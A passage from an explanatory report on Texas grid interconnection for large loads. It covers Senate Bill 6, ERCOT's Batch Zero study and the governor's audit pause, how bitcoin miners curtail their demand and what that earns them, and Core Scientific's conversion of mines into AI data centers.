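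Texas law requires large customers who connect after 2025 to let the grid operator, ERCOT, cut their demand in a grid emergency. ERCOT's chief executive explained in *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) that if a data center or mine locates beside a power plant that was running before September 1, 2025, ERCOT must still be able to use that plant to supply other customers in an emergency. This condition doesn't apply to developers who bring a new plant, so the law encourages them to add supply rather than draw on existing plants.

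The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, had to write detailed rules for Senate Bill 6. Its March 2026 proposal would have charged $300,000 to study a project above 250 MW, required security of $50,000 per megawatt, and added a nonrefundable fee of another $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

The nonrefundable fee would have been the most effective filter. On a gigawatt project it would be $50 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data center like the one at Corsicana. A developer who intends to build can afford that, but a speculator holding five such requests would lose $250 million. The fee on all 474 GW would total nearly $24 billion. By comparison, a $300,000 study fee is trivial even for a speculator.

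But in September 2026 the commission dropped the nonrefundable fee and gave projects longer to meet their deadlines for drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The longer deadlines help real projects whose transformers arrive late, but also let stalled projects keep their places in the queue for longer.

### Batch Zero

Fees can remove developers who aren't serious, but serious projects in the same area still affect each other's studies. Suppose the lines in one county can carry another 1,000 MW, and three developers each want 600 MW. Each project fits when studied alone, but once one developer commits, engineers have to redo the studies for the other two. With hundreds of requests, the restudies can continue almost indefinitely.

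In June 2026 the commission approved ERCOT's solution, a single study called Batch Zero. Engineers model all the eligible sites together and work out how much power each could draw in each year from 2028 to 2032. A 600 MW site, for example, might be allowed 200 MW in 2028 and the rest in 2031, after a new line is finished. The study also assigns each developer a share of the costs and lists the upgrades needed. According to ERCOT, customers who let it cut their power when local lines are congested have a separate way to connect.

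To get in, a project needed an existing study that met ERCOT's standards and a computer model of how its equipment would behave on the grid. In August Vegas gave legislators a preliminary count, based on data from July 28:

| Status | Projects | Requested load | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
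| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
| Excluded for lack of a model | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

Base load here means load that engineers treat as already committed when they study other projects. It includes sites already running, so not all 65 GW is new. Projects with studied load compete for the remaining capacity.

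More than half of the requested load had no qualifying study. The projects without one were, on average, about twice as large as those eligible for base load. This may be because developers who haven't yet paid for anything have little reason to request less.

The more serious developers also struggled with the technical requirements. By August, ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of the computer models and found only about 18% acceptable at first. Developers then had 24 days to fix the problems. A bad model could come from a speculative project, but just as easily from a real one whose engineers hadn't modeled a data center for ERCOT before.

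Applicants for base load faced the strictest tests. Depending on how they qualified, those not yet receiving power might have to attest that they had ordered any equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, signed binding contracts with builders, and told the utility to start work. Harris took similar risks voluntarily at Rockdale, where he ordered transformers before he had a lease.

### The governor's pause

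ERCOT was due to sort the Batch Zero projects into their categories by August 7, 2026. In a letter on August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the process before letting any of them proceed. He justified the order by citing data centers that had failed to comply with a state survey of their water and power use (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The audit was to cover much more, including who owned each project, what tax breaks it expected, whether it would generate its own electricity, and how it would limit noise.

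ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving data centers and mines of 75 MW or more permission to start drawing power. The order brought forward project verification that ERCOT had already planned. According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, ERCOT had intended to do it after classifying the projects and before the study results came out in April 2027. The governor added the questions about taxes, water and neighbors, and a rule that no project could advance until verification was finished.

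The pause was narrower than a ban on new data centers:

- **Stopped:** 17 large data centers and mines that had cleared every step except the final approval. They planned to reach 6,608 MW over about five years.
- **Allowed to connect:** data centers and mines between 25 and 75 MW, and large customers of other kinds, such as factories. In April, utilities knew of 157 data centers and mines in that middle range, totaling 8,766 MW.
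- **Still under study:** ERCOT asked to keep six large loads, totaling 1,959 MW, in its August stability assessment so that they wouldn't miss their planned start in early 2027. It wanted the same treatment for up to 17 others, totaling 6,874 MW, in November.

The middle-sized sites still had to answer the governor's questions about their effect on the community, but they could connect in the meantime. Their combined planned power use was greater than that of the large sites ERCOT was holding back.

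On September 3, ERCOT gave utilities provisional categories for their projects, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). The categories depended on the projects passing the audit. Developers who failed the audit or didn't respond would lose their place in Batch Zero, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

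As of December 5, 2026, the audit's result was still pending. ERCOT planned to file two reports on December 10, before the commission's December 17 meeting. One would cover whether projects qualified for Batch Zero, and the other would cover their local effects. State environmental regulators had already resumed reviewing data center permits in November, ending a separate pause that Abbott had ordered, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), but this did not restore any project's permission to draw power from the grid.

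The Batch Zero study will be late. "We will not have the study done by April 9, 2027," Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the commission, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). He couldn't yet give a new date. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies thought the 2027 legislative session might cause further delay.

The effect of the pause depends on which projects one counts. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Sonal Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. That is at most about $300,000 per megawatt, or two months' rent at Corsicana's rate. Far less load was about to connect. If the 17 sites that were ready to connect had grown evenly to 6.6 GW over five years, they would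 have added about 500 MW in the four and a half months between the order and the December meeting.

### Speculation or a real limit?

Texas officials mostly describe the new rules as a way to separate real projects from speculative ones, and plenty of evidence supports this. Most of the requested load had no usable study, and nobody expects Texas to connect 474 GW. On this view, the rules are little evidence of how fast a grid can connect a customer who has land, money and equipment. Such a customer might even benefit from the rules, because engineers will have fewer speculative projects to include in their studies.

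The more serious part of the queue is also very large. Projects eligible as base load totaled 65 GW, three quarters of Texas's record demand. Some of those sites were already running and others may fail the audit, but if only half of the 65 GW turned out to be both real and new, Texas would still need many more power plants and probably many new transmission lines, even with speculators out of the queue. ERCOT originally expected to publish the transmission plan for Batch Zero in the fall of 2027, and any new lines in it would be built after that.

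Speculation therefore explains why ERCOT needed new rules better than it explains the wait that serious projects now face. Miners who arrived in 2019 or 2022 could look for places where the lines had spare capacity, and there were few enough miners that their projects didn't constantly invalidate one another's studies. Many more AI developers are now looking for the same places. Sharing a queue with speculators causes some of the delay, but some would remain even if every request were genuine.

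The governor stopped the 17 sites that had cleared every other step. They had already been through ERCOT's studies, so a shortage of transmission doesn't explain the halt. He or his regulators could let them resume just as quickly. As in British Columbia, this kind of delay depends on what politicians want, and Texas politicians had been eager for the industry only a few years earlier.

Batch Zero should eventually provide a fairly good test of whether the main problem was speculation or the limits of the grid. If the audit removes most of the projects and the rest get nearly all the megawatts they requested for 2028, the main problem was speculation. If most of the projects pass but have to wait until 2031 or 2032 for much of their power, it was the grid. A mixture is more likely, with big differences between regions.

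A developer who first asked for power in August 2026 was too late for Batch Zero. Later batches will have their own rules, which ERCOT expects regulators to set in 2027. A large new customer can therefore no longer expect to match Whinstone's eight-month timeline through the ordinary process. The faster options are to stay below 75 MW, build a plant with no grid connection, take over a site that already has power, or agree to switch off when the grid is short of power.

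## How Texas miners cut their demand, and what it cost

Texas miners were switching off at times of high demand well before state law required any large customer to do so. Riot Platforms cut its electricity use by more than 95% at peak times during a heat wave in August 2023, according to its *Riot Produces 333 Bitcoin While Realizing Expanded Benefits of Power Strategy* (2023). That month it mined 333 bitcoin, worth about $9.3 million, and earned $31.7 million in credits toward its power costs, more than it had received in credits in all of 2022.

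In July, Riot had mined 410 bitcoin with the same number of machines. The 19% drop is about what an extra four or five hours of shutdown a day would produce. The lost production of 77 bitcoin was worth about $2.1 million, while the credits rose by about $24 million. July is an imperfect baseline, because Riot also switched off for part of that month and the difficulty of mining changes every two weeks, but neither problem is big enough to change the conclusion.

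Riot's only working mine in Texas at the time was at Rockdale, which drew 450 MW in April. A 95% cut from that level is about 430 MW, or 0.5% of the record demand Texas set on August 10. If every mine in the state had cut its demand by the same share, the total would have been around 3% of the record.

### Selling the power back

Most of the August money, $24.2 million, came from reselling electricity. Riot Platforms' *Riot Produces 362 Bitcoin in September 2023* (2023) explains that Riot buys much of its power in advance under long-term contracts and can sell that power back to its utility provider at the current market price when it switches off. Whinstone's fixed-price contract with TXU is one of these contracts.

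Suppose the contract price is $30 per megawatt-hour, the market price has jumped to $2,000, and a megawatt-hour produces $100 worth of bitcoin. Riot owes the $30 whether or not it mines, but it gets $100 if it keeps mining and $2,000 if it stops. The contract price doesn't affect the choice, so a miner with a fixed price still has a strong reason to respond to the market price.

In July 2022, Riot left 11,717 MWh unused and received $9.5 million in credits, according to Fortune (2022), which works out to about $810 per megawatt-hour. It mined 318 bitcoin instead of the 402 it could have mined at full power. At that month's average price of $21,634, the 84 bitcoin it didn't mine were worth $1.8 million, or about $155 per megawatt-hour. Riot didn't break the credits down, but an analyst at the investment bank B. Riley thought that most came from reselling power.

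When Riot resells a megawatt-hour, it gets roughly what a power plant would get for supplying one at the same moment. But its profit depends on having bought the power cheaply beforehand, with the right to resell it, and most households don't have that option. News reports tend to describe these sales as paying miners to shut down, as in The Block's *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August* (2023), which is only partly fair.

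### Standing by for emergencies

Another $7.4 million came from demand response programs, in which ERCOT pays customers to be available for cuts. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (Menati, Lee and Xie, 2022) describes two of them. In Responsive Reserve Service, a relay disconnects the customer automatically if the grid's frequency falls too low, or the customer cuts its use within ten minutes of an instruction. This service paid an average of $11.27 per megawatt for each hour on standby. Emergency Response Service, which ERCOT uses as a last resort before it has to black out neighborhoods, paid $6.03.

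A miner that kept one megawatt on standby all year would earn about $99,000 from Responsive Reserve Service and $53,000 from Emergency Response Service. It gets this money whether or not ERCOT calls on it, and it can keep mining in the meantime. It loses mining income only when ERCOT does call. If mining brings in $110 per megawatt-hour after paying for electricity, Responsive Reserve Service pays more than the miner loses as long as ERCOT calls for less than about 10% of the hours. Emergencies are much rarer than that, so standby payments suit miners well. Few other industries are suited to standby, because a factory that stops without warning may ruin whatever it was making.

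### Avoiding the summer transmission charge

The last benefit is a charge that Riot avoids, so it doesn't appear in the company's credits. Texas divides much of the cost of its transmission lines among customers according to how much electricity they use during four 15-minute intervals, when demand across the whole grid peaks in each month from June to September. This is the 4CP charge, short for "four coincident peaks".

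Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, work out what a 500 MW mine would pay if it ran at full power through all four. They use a rate of $4.96 per kilowatt per month from the local transmission company Oncor:

500 MW × 1,000 kW per MW × $4.96 × 12 months = $29.76 million a year.

That is about $7 per megawatt-hour when spread over every hour of the year. A mine that is off during all four intervals, which total only one hour, pays none of it.

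Nobody knows which intervals will count until the month is over, so a cautious miner has to switch off on many afternoons to be sure of being off during all four. According to Majumder and colleagues, the peaks nearly always fall between 4 and 6 p.m. If the 500 MW mine shut down for those two hours every day from June to September, it would use 122,000 MWh less electricity. It would still save about $244 per MWh forgone, more than a miner could earn from the same electricity in most recent years.

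Avoiding the transmission charge saves the miner more than it saves Texas. The lines already exist and somebody has to pay for them, so when a miner avoids the charge, other customers pay more. If all of the roughly 2.9 GW of mining capacity that Majumder and colleagues count in Texas avoided the charge at Oncor's rate, other customers would pay about $170 million more a year. But Texas plans its grid largely around peak demand, so a mine that reliably stays off at the peak could eventually spare other customers the cost of some new lines.

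### How Riot's income from switching off has changed

| | July 2022 | August 2023 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mined | 318 | 333 | 1,637 |
| Value of bitcoin mined | $6.9 million | $9.3 million | $116 million |
| Credits from resale | Most of the total | $24.2 million | $22.9 million |
| Credits from demand response | Not reported separately | $7.4 million | $1.7 million |
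| Total credits | $9.5 million | $31.7 million | $24.7 million |
| Credits relative to value of bitcoin | 138% | 340% | 21% |

Riot earned less from switching off in the third quarter of 2026 than in one month of 2023. EconoTimes reports that $22.9 million of the 2026 credits came from what Riot calls manual curtailment, in which it chose to stop mining and resold the power. Demand response fell from 23% of the total to 7%. Some of that 7% may come from outside Texas, because Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces First Quarter 2026 Production and Operations Updates* (2026) counts programs run by MISO, a grid operator centered on the Midwest, together with ERCOT's.

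August 2023 was therefore an exceptional month. Resale income depends on a handful of hours with extreme prices and can vary a lot from one month to the next. Riot's power cost after credits, for example, rose from 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2025 to 4.2 cents in September, according to Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces September 2025 Production and Operations Updates* (2025). The credits are still significant. In the third quarter of 2026 they came to about $15,000 for each bitcoin mined, while Riot's cost per coin, excluding depreciation, was $39,265, according to 品傳媒.

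### The price at which a miner stops

Miners measure their income by "hashprice", which is the revenue that one petahash per second (PH/s, or 1,000 terahashes per second) earns in a day. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) gives the usual formula:

hashprice = (new bitcoin per block + fees) × blocks per day × bitcoin price ÷ world hashrate.

The break-even power price follows from this and the machine's efficiency. Call the hashprice *H* and the efficiency *e*, in joules per terahash. A watt is a joule per second, so 1,000 terahashes per second take 1,000 × *e* watts, or *e* kilowatts. Over a day that is 24 × *e* kilowatt-hours, or 0.024 × *e* megawatt-hours. The miner earns *H* dollars from that electricity, so

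break-even price = *H* ÷ (0.024 × *e*) dollars per megawatt-hour.

Hashprice, the daily revenue from one petahash per second of mining capacity, was at a record low of $19.04 on December 6, 2026, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). Belov compares two Bitmain machines, the newer S21 XP, which uses 13.5 joules per terahash, and the older S19K Pro, which uses 23. At that hashprice, the S21 XP broke even with electricity at about $59 per megawatt-hour, and the S19K Pro at about $34.

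The same formula shows how quickly the limit can change. The other hashprices below come from CoinLab, Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026).

| Date | Hashprice | Break-even, new machine | Break-even, old machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $49.00 | $151 per MWh | $89 per MWh |
| December 2025 (average) | $37.89 | $117 | $69 |
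| November 2, 2026 | $33.10 | $102 | $60 |
| November 30, 2026 | $25.70 | $79 | $47 |
| December 6, 2026 | $19.04 | $59 | $34 |

These figures leave out cooling, repairs, pool fees and the cost of the machines, so the real limits are somewhat lower. The limits partly recover when enough miners stop, because difficulty then falls. Belov cites a forecast that the next adjustment would cut difficulty by 6.59%, which would raise hashprice by about 7% if nothing else changed. The old machine's break-even price would then be about $37.

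In 2022, miners' break-even electricity price was far above the usual market price. In an example from Menati and colleagues, one bitcoin takes 143 MWh to mine and sells for $25,000, or about $175 per megawatt-hour. The market price in Texas averaged $65 per megawatt-hour in the months that Majumder and colleagues studied. A miner could therefore keep running at a profit if the price rose from $40 to $80, but would lose money if it jumped to $1,000.

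By December 2026 that margin had disappeared. Both of Belov's machines would shut down at $65, although a few extreme hours pushed up that 2022 average and most hours were cheaper. A miner whose machines barely cover their power costs will switch off far more often than one in 2022 would have, but it may also go out of business, and the grid operator would then lose its demand response.

### What the hourly data show

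Company press releases are a poor guide to what miners do in general, since a company is most likely to publicize its best month. Majumder and colleagues had better data, which tracked the hourly electricity use of large mines in one part of Texas from spring to October 2022. The data cover mines of 75 MW or more, plus a small amount of other demand that the researchers couldn't separate out. ERCOT doesn't publish data on individual mines, so this is about as close as outside researchers have come to observing miners' electricity use directly.

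The mines used 371 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 71 MW. Demand usually stayed near its normal level but occasionally fell far below it, as one would expect from customers who ignore ordinary prices and shut down at high ones.

Demand from the mines fell as electricity prices rose, most clearly in the late afternoon. Between 3 and 7 p.m., the correlation between their demand and the price set a day ahead was −0.42 in summer and −0.29 in other months. During summer days, the mines also used less power as the temperature rose (a correlation of −0.40), while total demand on the Texas grid increased (0.89) because of air conditioning. Electricity was cheap at night, and the mines used slightly more of it when nights were hot, probably for cooling.

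Miners responded to the transmission charge as well as to prices. In June, August and September, day-ahead prices were not especially high, but the mines cut their demand about as sharply as they did in July. The researchers conclude that the miners must have been avoiding 4CP charges. They also found that miners seemed to predict the peak from recent demand, because the mines tended to use less electricity when Texas had used a lot at the same hour on the previous day. The evidence that miners were avoiding the charge is indirect, because a miner might also shut down on a hot afternoon in case prices jumped. But avoiding the charge and avoiding high prices can require shutting down on different days. In August 2023, demand peaked on the 10th, while the price peaked on the 11th, at about $4,000 per megawatt-hour.

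Majumder and colleagues found no short-term link between miners' electricity use and the price of bitcoin. They compared daily use with how fast bitcoin was rising or falling over 7, 14 and 21 days, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This makes sense if the break-even price was far above the price of electricity. A 10% fall in bitcoin would have lowered the break-even price from about $175 to $157, which would change the decision to mine or shut down in very few hours.

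The result is weak evidence about longer periods, because the researchers removed the upward trend in mining before comparing it with bitcoin's price. They did this because the industry was growing in 2022 while the price was falling. Over months, the price clearly matters. Hashrate Index attributes a fall in worldwide hashrate in late 2025 partly to a lower bitcoin price, and also to winter energy costs and reported enforcement actions. The link was also weak in 2022 because miners often kept their coins in the hope of a higher price, so they cared about the future price rather than the current one. Riot no longer fits that description. It sold 10,599 bitcoin in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times what it mined, according to *Riot Platforms Sold 79% of Its Bitcoin Last Quarter* (Daodu, 2026).

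Miners therefore do respond to price. The idea that they don't is understandable, because Majumder and colleagues cite an ERCOT observation from 2022 that large mines showed no flexibility on price within a single market interval, though they did change their demand from one interval to another. An aluminum smelter or a steel mill might respond the same way if its equipment were as easy to restart.

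ERCOT later found that mines responded differently even in the same conditions. Possible reasons include differences in machines, contracts and attitudes to risk. A machine that uses 23 joules per terahash becomes unprofitable at a much lower electricity price than one that uses 13.5, and a miner whose contract doesn't allow it to resell power gains much less by stopping. This is a serious problem for a grid operator, which needs to know how many megawatts of demand will disappear on the worst afternoon of the year and can't predict what a particular mine will do from the average behavior of miners in 2022. The statistical model of Majumder and colleagues explains fairly well when miners cut their demand in summer, but its predictions of how much electricity they used were off by an average of 64%.

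### What mines do to other people's bills

Even a mine that switches off when demand peaks uses electricity the rest of the time, which raises prices for other customers. Menati and colleagues estimated this effect with a synthetic Texas grid, a 2,000-node computer model that resembles the real network but doesn't reproduce it. Using demand and generation data from 2020, they added mines to the model for 61 summer days and calculated the cheapest way to supply all customers.

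| | Average price | Price from 3 to 5 p.m. | Standard deviation of hourly prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added mines | $27.18 per MWh | $42.60 | $11.63 |
| 840 MW at location B | $27.95 | $48.04 | $13.42 |
| 840 MW at location A | $30.19 | $49.10 | $51.06 |

The same 840 MW raised the average price by 3% in one place and 11% in the other. Prices differ between places mainly because transmission lines fill up. Once a line is full, a more expensive plant near the demand has to supply the next megawatt, so a little more demand can raise prices a lot.

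Texas demand averaged about 50 GW in the months of 2022 that Majumder and colleagues studied. At that level, the increases in the table would cost customers between $57 million and $221 million over the 61 days, if they all paid market prices. Many have fixed-price plans, so they would pay later, when they renewed. As in upstate New York, most of the money would go to power plant owners.

The simulation assumes that mines run at constant power around the clock, which differs sharply from what Majumder and colleagues observed. This probably makes the afternoon increases too large, but it matters less for the rest of the day, when real mines run at nearly full power. Another problem could make the averages too low. With 840 MW of mines at location A, the software found no workable solution on 18 of the 61 days, and if the averages leave those days out, they miss some of the worst conditions.

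Riot responds to complaints about mining by saying that its cuts help everyone else. It says its shutdowns in August 2023 helped prevent interruptions to other customers' service, and its chief executive, Jason Les, said a month later that mining was "contributing to the stability of the ERCOT electrical grid". The cuts do help compared with a mine that keeps running. But a mine that cuts its demand by 95% still uses the other 5% at the peak, so the grid is slightly worse off than it would be without the mine.

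A better argument for miners is that they buy spare electricity in the many hours when other demand is low, and so help to pay for power plants that everyone can use at the peak. The argument holds if the extra income keeps plants open or persuades investors to build more. It is weaker where a transmission line is already full. In the simulation, miners at location A earned more from switching off than those at location B because their own demand had raised prices more. A miner can therefore be paid partly for relieving a shortage it helped to cause.

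### Did switching off get miners connected sooner?

There is little sign that miners got connected sooner because they were willing to cut their demand. Whinstone started quickly at Rockdale mainly because of existing lines and early equipment orders. ERCOT's 2022 process required studies even if a mine planned to cut its demand, and it applied to mines as small as 20 MW if they were beside a power plant, according to Menati and colleagues. Riot was one of the most enthusiastic users of demand-reduction programs, but its Corsicana mine still took two years to get power.

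Flexible demand could in principle have helped a lot. At a third location in the simulation, the software found no solution on 44 of the 61 days when new mines drew a constant 100 MW. Menati and colleagues think this location might support more mining load if the mines adjusted their demand.

Planners could rely on miners to cut demand only if the miners committed to it, and most of the cuts were voluntary. A miner that avoids 4CP charges can decide to run through the peak if the price of bitcoin doubles. One that resells its power responds to prices, which may be low across the state while a particular line is overloaded. An engineer studying a connection has to allow for those cases. Standby programs and the emergency cuts that Senate Bill 6 requires of new customers are binding, but both are designed for the needs of the whole grid and don't necessarily relieve the line to the mine. ERCOT's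 newer option, in which customers accept cuts when local lines are congested, deals with the bottleneck directly, but those cuts would usually cost an AI company more than a miner.

Switching off did help miners grow indirectly. It lowered their power costs, which made more sites worth building and helped miners survive when bitcoin was cheap. It also let Texas add a couple of gigawatts of mining without needing as much extra generation on summer afternoons.

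## Core Scientific: turning working mines into AI data centers

Miners' grid connections were worth more to AI companies than to the miners. Core Scientific, one of the largest mining companies in North America, went bankrupt in 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, it was getting 92% of its revenue from colocation, which means housing other companies' computers (Chowdhary, 2026, *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*). Most of the sites it has converted already had power, so its record is good evidence of how long conversion takes once a site has power.

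### From bankruptcy to a tenant

In 2022 the price of bitcoin fell and electricity cost Core Scientific more than it had expected. The company emerged from bankruptcy on January 23, 2024, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for 2025. The next month it signed a contract with CoreWeave, which buys AI chips, installs them in other companies' buildings and rents out the computing power. Core Scientific had previously hosted thousands of CoreWeave's chips, from 2019 to 2022.

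CoreWeave's first contract with Core Scientific was for 16 MW in an Austin data center that had formerly housed Hewlett Packard. On June 3, 2024, CoreWeave signed up for another 200 MW at Core Scientific's existing sites. CoreWeave agreed to pay for the modifications, according to The Block's *Core Scientific signs 12-year deal with AI firm*. It then exercised a series of options for more capacity. The dates below come from Core Scientific's announcements, The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Expands AI Hosting at Core Scientific to 270MW* (2024) and Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave to secure 120MW from Core Scientific for GPU cloud*.

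| Contract signed | Power for computing | Original target |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (Austin) | 16 MW | 2024 |
| June 3, 2024 | 200 MW | First half of 2025 |
| June 25, 2024 | 70 MW | Second half of 2025 |
| Later in 2024 | 112 MW | First half of 2026 |
| Later in 2024 | 120 MW | Second half of 2026 |
| Early 2025 | About 70 MW, for a total of 590 MW | Early 2027 for the full 590 MW, as of March 2026 |

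### What conversion keeps and what it replaces

A mine's land, substation and utility agreement are its most valuable assets to an AI company, but most of the rest of the site has to change.

| | Typical mine | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Shed, warehouse or containers | Data hall, new or heavily rebuilt |
| Cooling | Fans that blow outdoor air | Liquid, often combined with air |
| Backup power | Usually none | Generators and batteries |
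| Supply within the site | One path to each machine | Duplicate paths, so one can fail or undergo repair |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection | High-capacity fiber |
| Security | Fences and cameras | Strict control over who enters each hall |

Cooling has to change because AI racks use so much power. An ordinary data center rack uses about 5 to 15 kilowatts, according to Core Scientific, while AI racks use 50 or more and increasingly exceed 100. AI companies can't simply spread their chips out, because the chips constantly exchange data.

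Utilities increasingly require large customers to pay for a minimum amount of demand each month, partly to stop them from reserving power they don't use. Core Scientific therefore planned to keep mining at sites under conversion, mainly to meet its existing power commitments. Riot may have a similar reason to keep its old machines running at Corsicana.

An existing power agreement may also have the wrong terms for an AI data center. Some of Core Scientific's contracts are for interruptible power, which the supplier can cut off at times. A mine can tolerate these interruptions, but an AI tenant would need a firmer contract or enough generators to cover them.

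### Fewer megawatts, at a much higher cost

About two thirds of a converted site's grid power is available for computing. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific had 1,426 MW of gross capacity, of which it could lease about 920 MW (65%) to customers. Denton, its largest site, has 394 MW of grid capacity and about 262 MW for AI computers. Galaxy, another miner that moved into AI, got a similar share at its Helios campus in West Texas, with 133 MW for computing from about 200 MW of grid power.

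The remaining third has to cover cooling on the hottest day, electrical losses and a safety margin. Mines need much less overhead. At the 10% that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumes, Denton could have powered about 360 MW of mining machines, so conversion reduced the computing load it could support by about a quarter. But the ratio depends on the design. Riot's lease at Corsicana provides for 910 MW of computing from a 1,000 MW connection.

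AI buildings are also much more expensive. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, which tracks the site using satellite images, permits and company statements, lists a $110 million interior fit-out of one existing building that should add about 20 MW. That is $5.5 million per megawatt, close to the $6 million expected for new construction at Corsicana and more than the $3.6 million Riot budgeted to refit buildings at Rockdale.

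Mine buildings are cheap enough to demolish. Core Scientific recorded $123 million of impairments for 2024, after correcting its accounts to write down mining assets that it had committed to demolish. The mining sites it leased that year probably had around 720 MW of grid capacity, judging by the first option, which converted 100 MW of mining infrastructure into 70 MW for AI. The write-down was therefore roughly $170,000 per megawatt. The mines originally cost more, because the write-down is net of depreciation and excludes the land and substations that Core Scientific kept. Even at five times the write-down, they would have cost less than $1 million per megawatt.

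In August 2026, Core Scientific paid about $444 million for a company with 440 MW of grid-connected capacity in Muskogee, Oklahoma, but no finished AI data center of that size (Nordqvist, 2026, *Core Scientific pays $444 million for 440MW Oklahoma power position*). That is about $1 million per megawatt of grid power, or $1.6 million per megawatt of computing at the usual ratio of grid power to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Denton cost $9.9 billion including its chips, or about $38 million per megawatt of computing. At these prices, connected power adds about 4% to the cost of a complete AI data center, so AI companies can easily outbid miners for it.

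### How long Denton took

Denton was still a growing mine in April 2024, when Core Scientific announced a 72 MW expansion there. Construction for AI began that November. Epoch AI gives these dates:

| Date | Months since construction began | Power for AI computers |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2025 | 7 | 8 MW |
| December 31, 2025 | 14 | 67 MW |
| Late February 2026 | 16 | 131 MW |
| July 3, 2026 | 20 | 262 MW |

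Seven buildings at Denton were running within 20 months of the start of construction, and one more is due in May 2027 after a nine-month fit-out. Core Scientific says that conventional large data centers typically take 18 to 24 months from site selection to energization, excluding the wait for a grid connection. Denton took about as long, even though it started with a site and a working substation. The existing power connection removed the wait before construction but doesn't seem to have made construction much faster.

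Core Scientific signed the Austin contract in February 2024 and was describing deliveries there by early June. The building was already a data center, with the backup power and cooling that a mine lacks. It was also much smaller, which exaggerates the difference, but the comparison still suggests that a finished data center is far quicker to fill than a mine that is already connected to the grid.

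Core Scientific's overall progress depends on whether one counts power that is switched on or power that the customer is paying for. In November 2025 the company still planned to have 250 MW ready for billing by the end of the year, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. The table compares its progress with the original targets, leaving out the 70 MW added in 2025. The later figures come from Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), Core Scientific and Basis Desk's *Core Scientific Q3 Colocation Revenue Hits $215M* (2026).

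| Date | Contracted with all AI customers | Originally due by then | Energized | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 590 MW | 216 MW | | At least 24 MW |
| March 2, 2026 | 590 MW | 286 MW | About 350 MW | Nearly 200 MW |
| First-quarter 2026 results | 590 MW | 286 MW | | 243 MW |
| November 5, 2026 | About 1,100 MW | 398 MW | | 485 MW |

CoreWeave was not paying for the first 216 MW until some time between March 2026 and the first-quarter results that spring, 21 to 23 months after the June 2024 contract. The target had been 13 months at most, so the first large delivery was at least eight months late.

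Core Scientific's later deliveries caught up. Even if 70 of the 485 MW it was billing for in November belonged to the 2025 addition, the remaining 415 MW was more than the 398 MW due by the end of June. So by November the company was at most about four months behind its original targets, and it may have been on time.

### What caused the delays

Rain was the most widely reported cause. In the summer of 2025, heavy rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete at Denton and delayed the work by roughly 60 days, according to Dow Jones' *CoreWeave’s Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* (2025). But the first 200 MW was due by the end of June, so summer storms can't be the main reason Core Scientific missed that target. They also account for only two of the eight or more months of delay.

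Earlier, in February 2025, Core Scientific said it had delayed some construction to make "design enhancements to further optimize GPU performance". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing. New AI chips can need different cooling and wiring, and their makers release them faster than builders can finish a large data center. Mines would rarely have this problem, because new mining machines can usually go on the same racks as the old ones.

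The original schedule was also too optimistic about equipment. Core Scientific says that high-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months or longer to arrive. At 12 to 18 months, equipment ordered when the contract was signed in June 2024 would have arrived between June and December 2025, just before the deadline or well after it. To meet the deadline reliably, Core Scientific needed equipment that it already had, had ordered earlier or could get unusually quickly. The company also describes a growing shortage of electricians, engineers and other skilled workers, though neither it nor CoreWeave blamed a particular delay at Denton on labor.

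A shortage of power doesn't explain the delays. In March 2026 Core Scientific had energized about 350 MW but was billing for less than 200 MW. At the end of 2025 about 130 MW of the Denton campus, half the site, had power, but only 67 MW was ready for CoreWeave's chips. Core Scientific expects equipment and labor to matter more for construction times in the coming years, though it has an interest in this view because it sells sites that already have power.

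Conversions don't have to run late. Galaxy finished the first phase of Helios on schedule in July 2026.

### The failed merger and the second customer

In July 2025 CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, for about $9 billion in stock, a deal that would have given it 1.3 GW of capacity, Bisnow reported. That is about $7 million per megawatt of grid power, far more than Core Scientific later paid at Muskogee, but CoreWeave would also have got partly converted sites and stopped paying rent on them. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal on October 30. The hedge fund Two Seas Capital, the most prominent opponent, thought the price was too low and didn't want to depend on CoreWeave's volatile stock.

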